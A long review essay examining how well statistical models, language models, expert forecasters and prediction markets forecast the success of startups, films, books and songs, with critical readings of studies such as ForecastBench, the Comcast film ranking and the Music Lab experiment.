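Education is a weaker and more troubling signal. Graduates of the world's ten highest-ranked universities succeeded at 2.2 times the average rate in Mahesh and colleagues' data. But among the founders Ihlamur's model picked, those who failed had more prestigious degrees, on average, than those who succeeded. Griffin and colleagues' questions include whether the founder has a doctorate from a prestigious institution, has worked in venture capital, has a strong personal brand or lives in California.

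A forecaster could reward such pedigree even if it doesn't help founders run their companies better. Raising $500 million counts as success, so if investors prefer founders from famous universities, those founders will succeed more often by this definition. A fund that follows the forecast then gives them more money, which strengthens the link in the next set of data. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may encode pedigree and that some could stand in for protected characteristics such as race or sex. They argue that investors can find and delete such questions because the list is readable. That works for a question about universities but less well for one about media coverage, whose link to privilege is harder to see.

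### Forecasting from company data

A company's description can provide information that its founder's career history does not. *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs, 2024) used 20,172 profiles from Crunchbase, a database of companies, and found that startups' descriptions of themselves accounted for a significant part of the model's predictive power.

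*CrunchLLM* (Sadia and Cheng, 2025) fine-tuned small open models on Crunchbase data to predict whether a company had been sold or gone public. The best model was right 89% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard classifier and about 50% for the same kinds of models before fine-tuning. But the inputs include total funding, the number of investors and the number of executives, taken from a 2025 copy of the database. A company that went public years ago will have more of all three, so the model could be recognising success that had already happened.

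The test also contained equal numbers of successes and failures. A model with the reported 83% precision on that test would be right in only about 20% of its picks if 5% of companies succeeded. The reported F1 of 0.90 cannot be correct, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which were 0.83 and 0.82.

### Newer models and real investments

Newer models have not clearly done better, though few tests include them. When Griffin and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the checklist instead of GPT-4o-mini, F0.5 fell from 9.7% to 4.8%, because the newer model's questions were much less varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 7.9%.

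*PHBench* uses 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote for new products, to test how well models predict which companies will raise a Series A within 18 months. A Series A is usually a company's first large round of venture funding, and only 0.78% raised one in that time. On the validation set, a simple statistical model trained on past launches had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.725 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.713 for Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini models saw only the product category and figures such as votes and comments, not the product's name or description. The comparison therefore favours methods that learn from numbers and does not show how well a 2026 model would judge the product itself.

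Newer models are also more likely to know how old companies fared, so *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) reports its main results with the much older GPT-3.5. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) instead uses outcomes only a few months away, ranking the 196 startups in one Y Combinator batch just before they present to investors. Counting Google mentions from before the application deadline identified 14 of the top 20. But only 11 startups had sales or usage data, and the ranking scored the rest by later Google mentions, so this method mostly used earlier mentions to predict later ones. Benhenda did not test a language model.

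As of early December 2026, no fund appears to have published a prospective record of investments chosen by these methods. Csaszar and colleagues recorded their Kickstarter forecasts in advance, but those forecasts covered pledges over a few weeks. Griffin and colleagues point out that their results measure screening, not returns, which also depend on whether a fund can get into a deal and at what price.

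Many of the claims that models beat investors come from people who work in venture capital. Yigit Ihlamur is an author of *VCBench*, *Rule Forest*, *Policy Induction* and the papers by Kumar and Mahesh and their colleagues. hunted.space's *Predict the next Series A from a ProductHunt launch* identifies him as co-founder and general partner of Vela Partners, a venture capital firm that presents itself in Product Hunt's *Leading quant VC* as a leader in quantitative investing. The firm benefits if people believe its methods work. The group has also published results unfavorable to its methods, including the near tie between its checklist and a plain prompt, and has released half of the benchmark's profiles for others to test.

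## Films and books: forecasts from text, models and markets

The startup founders' profiles described their careers but not the product. Film records usually describe both the people and the product. A planned film has a cast and a director as well as a synopsis and a genre, and later it has a budget and an audience that looks it up online. Researchers had learned a good deal about what each of these adds to a forecast before anyone asked a language model to make one.

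### Films before language models

Studios choose films from scripts, so the earliest content forecasts used scripts too. Jehoshua Eliashberg and colleagues did the best-known work, from 2007 onwards. *Early Predictions of Movie Success* (Lash and Zhao, 2015) explains that such studies relied on experts who read each story and rated whether the hero was logical, the premise clear and the ending believable. The samples stayed small because this was slow and few scripts were available in a standard format.

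Lash and Zhao used plot synopses instead, for 2,506 films released between 2000 and 2010. They used a program to find 30 groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "police, murder, drug, prison, kill", and to measure how much of each group a synopsis contained. They added the genre, the age rating, the season of release and the past records of the actors and director, all of which an investor would know before filming begins.

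Success here means return on investment, (revenue − budget) / budget. *Evan Almighty* cost $175 million and took $100 million at the box office, a return of −43%. *Super Troopers* cost $3 million and took $18.5 million, a return of 517%. Only 36% of the films took more at the box office than they cost to produce. The correlation between revenue and return across all the films was just 0.077, so a good forecast of ticket sales may be of little use to an investor. The figures leave out DVD sales and merchandise, which makes some films look less profitable than they were.

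The system picked out the most profitable 30% of films with an AUC of 0.863. Models limited to older measures, such as star power, genre and rating, reached 0.67 to 0.70. In one of the team's models, the strongest predictor was the average profit of earlier films that the same actors and director had made together, with a weight of 0.143. An R rating came next and counted against a film (−0.058), followed by the director's past revenue (0.039). The largest weight for any plot topic was −0.012, for war stories. If these weights are on a common scale, the cast and director mattered much more than the plot.

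Lash and Zhao did not test the synopsis on its own. Removing all their new features at once cut the AUC to 0.616, but those features included profit records as well as plot topics. Their test also mixed films from all eleven years, so the system could learn from films of 2010 before predicting a film of 2001. An investor would not have data on later films.

*Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success* (Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész, 2012) measured audience interest before release by counting views and edits of the Wikipedia articles on 312 films released in the United States in 2010. Page views alone predicted opening-weekend revenue about as well as the number of cinemas showing the film. A forecast combining views, edits, and the numbers of editors and cinemas reached an R² of 0.77 about a month before release.

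The forecasts were only partly made a month ahead, because they used the number of cinemas showing each film on its opening weekend, which distributors usually settle late. That number also reflects the distributors' own forecast of demand. The predictions were good for big films such as *Inception* and *Toy Story 3* and poor for small ones such as *Never Let Me Go*, whose articles had few readers. On a set of 24 mostly successful films, R² rose to 0.94, but the model was fitted and tested on the same 24.

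Mestyán and colleagues report two older results that show how hard the task is without such signals. A neural network using facts known before release sorted films into nine revenue classes and placed 36.9% in exactly the right one. Another model combined basic facts with the text of critics' early reviews and reached an R² of 0.671. Those critics had already seen the film, so their reviews are a different kind of evidence from a script.

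### Ranking new films at Comcast

A streaming service has to decide which new films to feature before anyone has watched them. Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, tested language models on this problem with viewing data from Comcast, the American cable company where most of the researchers work. The prompt described the model as an expert helping an editor and asked it to rank newly released films by expected popularity, with a score and reasons for each. The study measured popularity by what the service's users went on to watch.

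The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not recall the films' results. They could have known about casting announcements, but an editor could have known about those too.

The baseline used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to turn each film's description into a list of numbers. It ranked films by how close their numbers were to the average of the 100 most popular titles in the preceding weeks, assuming that viewers will want more of what they are already watching. This ranking put the most popular film first twice as often as a random order did, and it identified 48% more of the top three.

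The table shows how much better or worse three sizes of Meta's Llama model did than this baseline, averaged over ten runs. Each row adds information to the prompt, except that the synopsis row leaves out the genre.

| Information in the prompt | Most popular film ranked first, 405 billion parameters | Top three found, 405 billion | Top three found, 70 billion | Top three found, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
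| Genre | −80% | −17% | −10% | −16% |
| Synopsis | −25% | +19% | +17% | −3% |
| Genre, synopsis, age rating, character types, mood, era | −17% | +8% | −19% | −13% |
| All of these plus cast, crew and awards | +28% | +31% | +25% | −3% |

Every model did worse than the baseline when given only a film's genre. In picking the single most popular film, the baseline was right twice as often as a random order would be, and the largest model given only genre was right only about 0.4 times as often. Agah and colleagues conclude that a genre label gives the model too little information.

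The synopsis provided most of the useful information for picking the top three films. Multiplying the gains together shows that, with the synopsis alone, the largest model found about 1.8 times as many of them as a random order would, and about 1.9 times as many with the full description. Cast, crew and awards mattered more for picking the biggest hit, where the model's accuracy rose from 1.5 times chance with the synopsis to 2.6 times with the full description. Mood, era and character types helped little and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the synopsis already conveys them.

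The language model's lead depends on the choice of baseline. A version of BERT given only the synopses picked the top film 2.7 times as often as chance, slightly better than the largest Llama model given all the information. Agah and colleagues used the other version of BERT as their baseline because it did better on the top three.

The test may also have been small. The paper reports percentage gains but not the number of films. The baseline models beat chance at naming the top film by 33%, 100% and 166%, which would fit a random order being right three times and the models four, six and eight times. In that case, the largest Llama model's 28% lead amounts to fewer than two films. Comcast's editors did not rank the same lists, so the test does not show whether the model would improve on their choices.

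Comparing films in pairs was no better than ranking the whole list at once, and sometimes worse, although pairwise comparison had worked well for Csaszar and colleagues on Kickstarter projects. Agah and colleagues suggest that pairs work best when all the items answer the same question. A random batch of new releases does not, and the film lists were also short.

### Forty films from 2022

Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui (2024), in *Data-Driven Portfolio Management for Motion Pictures Industry*, report much more impressive figures for actual revenue. They trained ordinary statistical models on about 6,000 films from 1980 to 2020 and tested them on 40 films from 2022. One model sorted each film into one of three revenue classes, and another estimated the amount. The estimates were off by 17% on average. The first model put six of the 40 films in the wrong class, which is 15%, though the paper gives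 12.5%.

The language model played a minor part. ChatGPT rated the fame of each film's director, writer and lead actor from 0 to 10, given their names and the year of release. The other inputs included the budget, the running time, and the film's IMDb score and number of votes. People mostly vote after seeing a film, so the vote count roughly tracks the size of its audience. Distributors could not have had that number when choosing which films to back, so the 17% error is not evidence of forecasting.

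ChatGPT's training data probably did not include the results of the 40 test films, since for most versions available in 2023 the data ended in September 2021. For the training films, however, its answers may reflect later events. If asked how famous an actor was in 1994, it may draw on everything that has happened since, including the success of the film itself. Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui raise this objection to human experts, saying they cannot set aside a celebrity's later career, but not to ChatGPT.

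The study's own check makes this worry more serious. Without the three fame scores, R² among the lower-grossing films fell from 0.82 to 0.21 in one model. Three ratings on a ten-point scale should not add so much to a forecast that already includes the budget and the number of votes. ChatGPT's ratings of 100 people working in 2023 were within 9.2% of those given by a panel of five experts, but that shows only that it judges current fame much as people do.

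### Books and their readers

A publisher can judge a complete manuscript, which is far more than a synopsis, but readers barely agree on which books are good. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 star ratings that 67,012 people had given to 49,674 books on Goodreads. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30%.

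Comparing 3.5% with 30% exaggerates the reader's part, because the 30% measures how generous each reader is overall. A reader who gives every book an extra star still prefers the same books. Leaving generosity aside, the book accounts for 3.5 / 69.7, or about 5%, of what remains. The other 95% is individual taste, mood and chance, so readers still agree very little. Among people who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the book's share of the total rose to 7.7%.

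Readers also noticed different things in the same book. Rosenbusch and Korthals had GPT-4o mark whether each of 26,699 fiction reviews mentioned things such as boredom, confusion and characters. If one review called a book addictive, another person's review of the same book was about 1.5 times as likely to do so, and the same person's review of a different book was about twice as likely.

They conclude that a stranger's opinion of a book is worth nothing to someone choosing what to read. For a publisher the picture is less bleak, because small shared differences add up over many readers. If two readers' ratings of a book have a correlation of r = 0.035, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

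nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 readers this is 3.5 / 4.5, or about 0.78, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 with the average over a very large audience. For one reader, the correlation is 0.19. An editor's own enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to the public's, and a model trained on averages over many readers has a much steadier target.

But a book's average rating is a weak guide to its sales, because it comes only from people who chose to read the book. In 2019 Xindi Wang and colleagues forecast sales from facts known before publication and found that the publishing house was a strong factor in every genre they studied. For thrillers and mysteries, the author's earlier sales were also highly important. The publisher predicts sales partly because large publishers select books they expect to sell and partly because they then promote them.

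There is less evidence on the text itself. Rosenbusch and Korthals cite an analysis of 60,000 works of fiction by Boyd and colleagues, which found that no narrative structure was more popular than the others. A language model can analyze far more of a novel than its plot structure, but the low agreement among readers limits what any analysis of the text could reveal about one person's enjoyment.

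### Markets for films

The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a website founded in 1996, gave films a prediction market long before most other subjects had one. Players buy shares in films with play money. A share pays one "Hollywood dollar" for every million dollars the film earns in the United States and Canada in its first four weeks of wide release, so a price of 80 is a forecast of $80 million. David Pennock and colleagues reported in 2001 that these prices predicted box-office results accurately, and that the prices of the exchange's Oscar, Emmy and Grammy contracts matched how often the nominees won.

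Real-money markets on films have been harder to set up. In 2010 the US Congress banned futures contracts on box-office takings after film studios objected to two planned exchanges. Polymarket, an online market where people trade with cryptocurrency, has since listed contracts on opening weekends. These usually depend on whether takings fall within a stated range or pass a threshold, so a forecast close to the actual takings can still score badly.

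Luck can decide which forecaster looks better over a handful of yes-or-no questions, though it evens out over many. *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* opened on the same weekend in July 2023 and earned about $162.0 million and $82.5 million that weekend in the United States and Canada, so *Barbie* fell about $3 million short of doubling *Oppenheimer*. A forecaster who expected $170 million and $80 million was within 5% on both films, but would have predicted that *Barbie* would at least double *Oppenheimer*. Giving that outcome a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. A forecaster who expected $100 million and $90 million was badly wrong about *Barbie*, but would have scored 0.01 by giving the same outcome a 10% chance.

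Large collections of markets are generally well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found this across about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The analysis also found a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

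### Models, expert forecasters and market prices

Language models can easily copy a market's forecast but have difficulty beating it. The largest comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, models give probabilities for 500 new questions about events that have not happened yet, so they cannot recall the answers. None of the questions requires judging a script or a manuscript. Half are "dataset questions" generated automatically from statistics, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket and three similar platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

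Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, set the human standard. In autumn 2025 they led with a Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5 did better on market questions than several newer models because it was copying the current market price, which was included in the prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

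In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the benchmark's 100-point index. Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI system to pass the superforecasters on market questions. Overall, the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

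That statement is based on a test of whether the data rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but they are also consistent with a modest gap in either direction. The Institute adds that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. It also argues that some market questions are look-up questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Its sharpest criticism is that nobody had checked whether the new leaders copy market prices as GPT-4.5 did. The 0.994 figure came from the Institute's own researchers and concerned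 one model from early 2025, so it is a reason to check the 2026 systems but not evidence that they copy prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, did part of that check in August using the benchmark's published forecasts. The index runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The table gives approximate scores on market questions.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
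| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system, 2026 | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the test models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged. Without it, they did barely better than an uninformed guess. These models had no search tools and many were old, so their scores without the price understate what a current system could do. Even so, much of an ordinary score can come from the price.

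Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. The market was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and no entry was demonstrably more accurate than the market after correcting for the number of tests. The post says the entries were compared with the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. No entry could have matched that newer price's accuracy by copying the price in its prompt, so the count of 442 is somewhat harsh.

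Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard before any results existed, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for its high score on largely the same questions. Cassi and the superforecasters also did not answer the same set of questions, so the one-point gap between them is not a direct comparison.

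*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, however, reports that language models added almost no information beyond the market price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models.

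Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, according to its reasoning, had relied on market trackers. For the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. The company's own *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. This is weaker evidence than 16 races suggest, because the superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and a single correct hunch about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

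The cleanest comparison of AI and human forecasters comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It gives the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, to AI systems and ten of its best human forecasters at the same time, and hides the humans' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots trailed the humans by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points, a gap that could be due to chance. The spring result appeared in September, after Good Judgment had written that humans led every contest by a large margin.

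*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the latest gap between the human and bot teams was 0.26 points (p = 0.935), so the two were about equally accurate. However, four of the ten humans beat every individual bot. Choosing the bots carefully mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points. Including weak forecasters had also hurt the combined rankings in the Kickstarter contest.

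The best AI systems thus forecast news events about as well as the best people when they have search tools and, on ForecastBench, a market price to start from. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees and asks how far this ability extends to other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens first. A studio's questions are mostly conditional, such as how much a film would earn with a different lead actor or a summer release. A market that trades only on the film as planned has no price for these questions.

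## Hit songs and the limits set by social influence

A film opens only once, so nobody can see how it would have done if its first audiences had chosen differently. The Music Lab experiment made that comparison possible for songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and randomly assigned visitors to separate copies of the same market. All songs started with zero downloads in every copy. If a song did well in one copy and badly in another, its quality could not explain the difference.

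### One market, run many times

The songs came from a site where bands posted their own music. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. From October 2004 to March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of bands and song titles and could play any song. After rating it from one to five stars, they could download it.

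A fifth of the visitors chose songs without any information about other people's choices. The rest went to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, with new participants, the influence worlds listed the songs from most to least downloaded, which made the counts much harder to ignore. Visitors to these worlds had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song at the time and about a 5% chance of playing one of middling popularity, compared with about 20% and 7% in experiment 1.

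The downloads of visitors who saw no counts show how much people like each song when they choose independently. Salganik and colleagues call a song's popularity in this group its quality. A follow-up, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), uses the word "appeal" instead, which fits better because the downloads reflect the tastes of one group of young listeners, not the judgment of experts.

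### Inequality and unpredictability

A song's market share m is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has nearly everything. For S songs whose shares add up to 1,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

If three songs have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the gaps between pairs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The double sum counts each gap twice and comes to 2.0, so G = 2.0/6 = 0.33.

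Unpredictability is the difference between a song's share in one world and its share in another, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. The researchers split the independent visitors at random into two halves, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. Even these halves differ a little, because 700 people are a limited sample. The unpredictability figures in the table come from a reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

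| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent visitors | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent visitors | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The average song had a share of 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 points between two worlds is more than half of an average song's success. Inequality and unpredictability both clearly rose when participants could see the counts. The evidence that making the counts more prominent increased inequality is strong, since every influence world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. The effect on unpredictability is less certain than the 2006 paper suggests. Salganik and Watts put the p-value of that increase at about 0.06, and the two experiments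 also drew different participants, with 36% women in one and 74% in the other.

Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs with the most appeal varied most in market share, so failure was easier to forecast than success. Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts miss hits. An expert who judges songs well and knows the public's taste may still be unable to foresee which songs the first few hundred listeners will happen to push up the list.

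### What perfect market research would be worth

Salganik and Watts asked how much an executive would gain from knowing every song's appeal in advance. They measured a forecast's error by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual market shares of all 48 songs. In experiment 2, an executive who knew nothing and gave each song 1/48 of the market would have had an error of 0.77. One who used the shares among independent visitors would have had an error of 0.65. Even very good market research, with more than 1,400 listeners from the target audience, would therefore have reduced the error by only 16%.

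The size of the reduction depends on the listeners. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, in two influence worlds and one independent world. Inequality was about as high as in experiment 2, but knowing the songs' appeal reduced the error by 38%. These participants played about twice as many songs each, so a good song was less likely to go unheard.

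A song's success in one market was nearly useless for predicting its success in another. Using the results of a world in experiment 3 to forecast a world in experiment 2 reduced the error by only 2%, and forecasting in the other direction increased it by 3%. Tastes differed between the groups. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of six of the eight worlds in experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of experiment 3. Each result was also partly luck, which made it a poor predictor of another. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons only suggestive because they did not design the experiment to make them.

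### Do crowds correct their mistakes?

The main challenge to the Music Lab's conclusions comes from *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), which split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The later half followed the songs' appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In experiment 1, the rank correlations between downloads and appeal were between 0.57 and 0.69 in the earlier half and between 0.73 and 0.81 in the later half. The later values are close to the benchmark of 0.79 from equally large samples of visitors who saw no download counts. In experiment 2, the correlations in the later half were between 0.46 and 0.74, compared with a benchmark of 0.75.

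The argument is that a song's undeserved lead lasts only if the next listener's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by accident 95% of the early listeners choose A. If later listeners weigh their own taste and the crowd's equally, (15 + 95)/2 = 55% of them choose A, a smaller majority than the one they saw. Once this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is 75%, the next listeners choose A 45% of the time, and the lead keeps shrinking. For the lead to last, people would have to follow the crowd almost completely, and in the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed they did not.

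The strongest test, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the download counts partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the best-liked songs appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt reanalyzed the pairs of songs that had swapped places and found that the better song always regained some of its lost popularity. In one world, the top song was shown at the bottom of the list but still got 99 downloads from the later participants, while the song it had swapped with got 58.

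Krumme and colleagues explain how such recovery can happen. Visitors chose which song to play and then whether to download it, and in their account the counts affected only the first choice. Visitors to the influence worlds of experiment 2 did download slightly more of the songs they played (40.1% against 37.7%), but the counts may have led them to better songs. If the account is right, a forecaster who reads the lyrics or analyses the sound can at best estimate how listeners will respond once they press play. Whether they press play depends on the title, the song's place on the list and what earlier visitors did.

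Over time, the ranking of the songs corrects itself more than the size of the hits does. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model of experiment 2 for 100,000 plays instead of 2,500, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and unpredictability fell only from 1.2 to about 0.8 percentage points. Unpredictability almost vanished among simulated listeners who saw no counts. So in the long run a forecaster may rank songs fairly well but will still make large errors in predicting how many copies each will sell.

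Real markets also lack some of the conditions that allowed the recovery. Every song stayed on the Music Lab menu until the end, whereas a record company can stop promoting a single that starts slowly. van de Rijt excludes such cases from the argument, as well as those where media attention or limited shelf space keeps people from finding the alternatives. Visible popularity can also narrow what people make, not just what they choose. In Gautheron and colleagues' *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, 1,008 people took part in an experiment where they picked a small drawing and altered it for the next person. Showing how often others had picked each drawing raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 and made the drawings less varied.

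### A simulated ceiling

The Music Lab shows that prediction has a ceiling, but not how high that ceiling is in a larger market. Martin and colleagues estimated it for posts on Twitter, where their best forecasts reached an R² of 0.48. They simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users, a few of them very well connected, as on Twitter. Each user who received a post passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability. The researchers represented a post's quality by its reproduction number, the average number of further people each sharer reaches. They ran 8 billion simulated cascades, 1,000 for each combination of starting user and quality, to see how much identical posts differed in success.

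When all posts were equally good, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of about 0.93, based only on who posted first and how many contacts that person had. When quality varied between posts by only 15%, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's quality exactly. This is probably because variation produces some very contagious posts, whose reach differs most from one run to the next.

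Imperfect knowledge of quality lowers the limit on prediction further. In simulations with a reproduction number of 0.3, the best attainable R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in judging quality rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably not far above what they achieved with real data. That is plausible, but the simulated numbers come from a simplified model of retweets and don't establish a limit for songs. R² also depends heavily on the few largest cascades, so the limit might be different for ranking posts or picking the ten best.

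### Hit song science

Researchers were already trying to predict hits from recordings when the Music Lab results appeared. In 2005 Ruth Dhanaraj and Beth Logan trained a classifier on sound and lyrics to recognise number-one songs, and found the lyrics more useful than the sound. In 2008 François Pachet and Pierre Roy reported a negative result in *Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science*. Later teams reported better results, with accuracies of about 60% to 87%, but these figures are hard to compare because the teams used different charts and definitions of a hit.

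Zhao, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Classification Approaches for Hit Song Prediction*, report one of the highest accuracies, 89.1%. They used 3,581 songs that had appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 2007 and 2017. The 507 songs that reached the top ten counted as hits, and the other 3,074 as non-hits. The paper also mistakenly lists the Music Lab experiment, which tested no classifier, as a failed attempt to reproduce Dhanaraj and Logan's result.

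The table shows results on the fifth of the songs held back for testing. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, produced the 89.1%. The last row is the score for calling every song a non-hit.

| Information used | Random forest, accuracy | Random forest, AUC | Logistic regression, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 71.1% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sound and original chart metadata | 74.8% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
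| Sound and engineered metadata | 87.6% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Sound, engineered metadata and lyrics | 89.1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Always "non-hit" | 85.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The headline accuracy is thus only about three percentage points better than that of a rule that never predicts a hit, a difference of some 23 songs out of about 716. The AUC is a fairer measure. Predictions from sound alone were not much better than guessing. Adding metadata raised the AUC sharply, and then adding the topic of the lyrics made almost no difference.

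Zhao and colleagues engineered three metadata features: the genre, the topic of the title, and "popularity continuity", a score for how many weeks the song had spent on the chart. All five types of classifier they tested used the last one. A song that reaches the top ten usually stays on the chart longer than one that peaks at 80, so the number of weeks partly records the success that the classifier is supposed to predict. The feature should cover only the weeks before the forecast, but the study treats each song as a single undated record, so the count may include weeks after the song had peaked. The logistic regression did just as well with the original metadata, which already included weeks on the chart.

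A record company deciding whether to release a song has no such number. It must also judge songs that may never chart, whereas every song in the study had already reached the top 100. Limiting the study to these songs makes chart history available, which inflates the overall score. It also removes nearly all the failures, so the study tests only whether sound and lyrics can be used to tell big hits from smaller ones. Their poor results may therefore understate how useful they would be for predicting success among all new recordings.

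Choosing non-hits from outside the charts can make the task too easy. Salganik and colleagues found that many of the roughly 42,000 bands on the site that supplied their songs had posted recordings of very poor audio quality. A classifier that had to separate chart hits from a random sample of such songs could score well just by detecting professional recording quality, which would not help a company choose between two professional recordings.

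Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, gave higher scores, up to 95.1%. But Zhao and colleagues had balanced the training set with artificial hits that blended the features of real ones. Some of these near-copies probably ended up in both the training and test portions, which would inflate the scores. The 89.1% is more reliable because it comes from real songs that the classifiers had not seen.

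Neither this study nor the work on AI-generated songs described below asked people who sign artists for a living to judge the same songs. Salganik and Watts cite an estimate that major record companies lose money on 90% of the artists they sign. They also cite the case of Carly Hennessy, whose first album cost $2.2 million to make and market and sold 378 copies in its first three months. Such losses do not show that the companies forecast badly, because when hits are rare and very profitable, a company that backs ten artists to find one star may be choosing well.

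### Popularity and appeal in AI-generated songs

Later systems replaced hand-picked features with representations that a neural network learns from large amounts of music or text. *Lyrics Matter* (Choudhary, Rao and Bhattacharyya, 2025) predicts popularity from a language model's representations of lyrics. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) uses learned representations of sound to predict the popularity of songs that people generated with the AI music services Suno and Udio. These songs usually have no famous performer or record label behind them, so the recording itself should account for more of their success.

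Husain and Herremans trained their system on about 211,000 songs, or 10,000 hours of audio, and tested it on about 25,000 others. An existing music model called MERT turns each 30-second stretch of a song into lists of numbers, and a small network uses these to predict how many streams and likes the song received. The target is a score based on the song's percentile p among all songs:

score = 100 × (p/100)^3.106

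The exponent gives a song at the 80th percentile a score of 50 and the median song a score of about 12, so the scale mainly separates very popular songs from each other.

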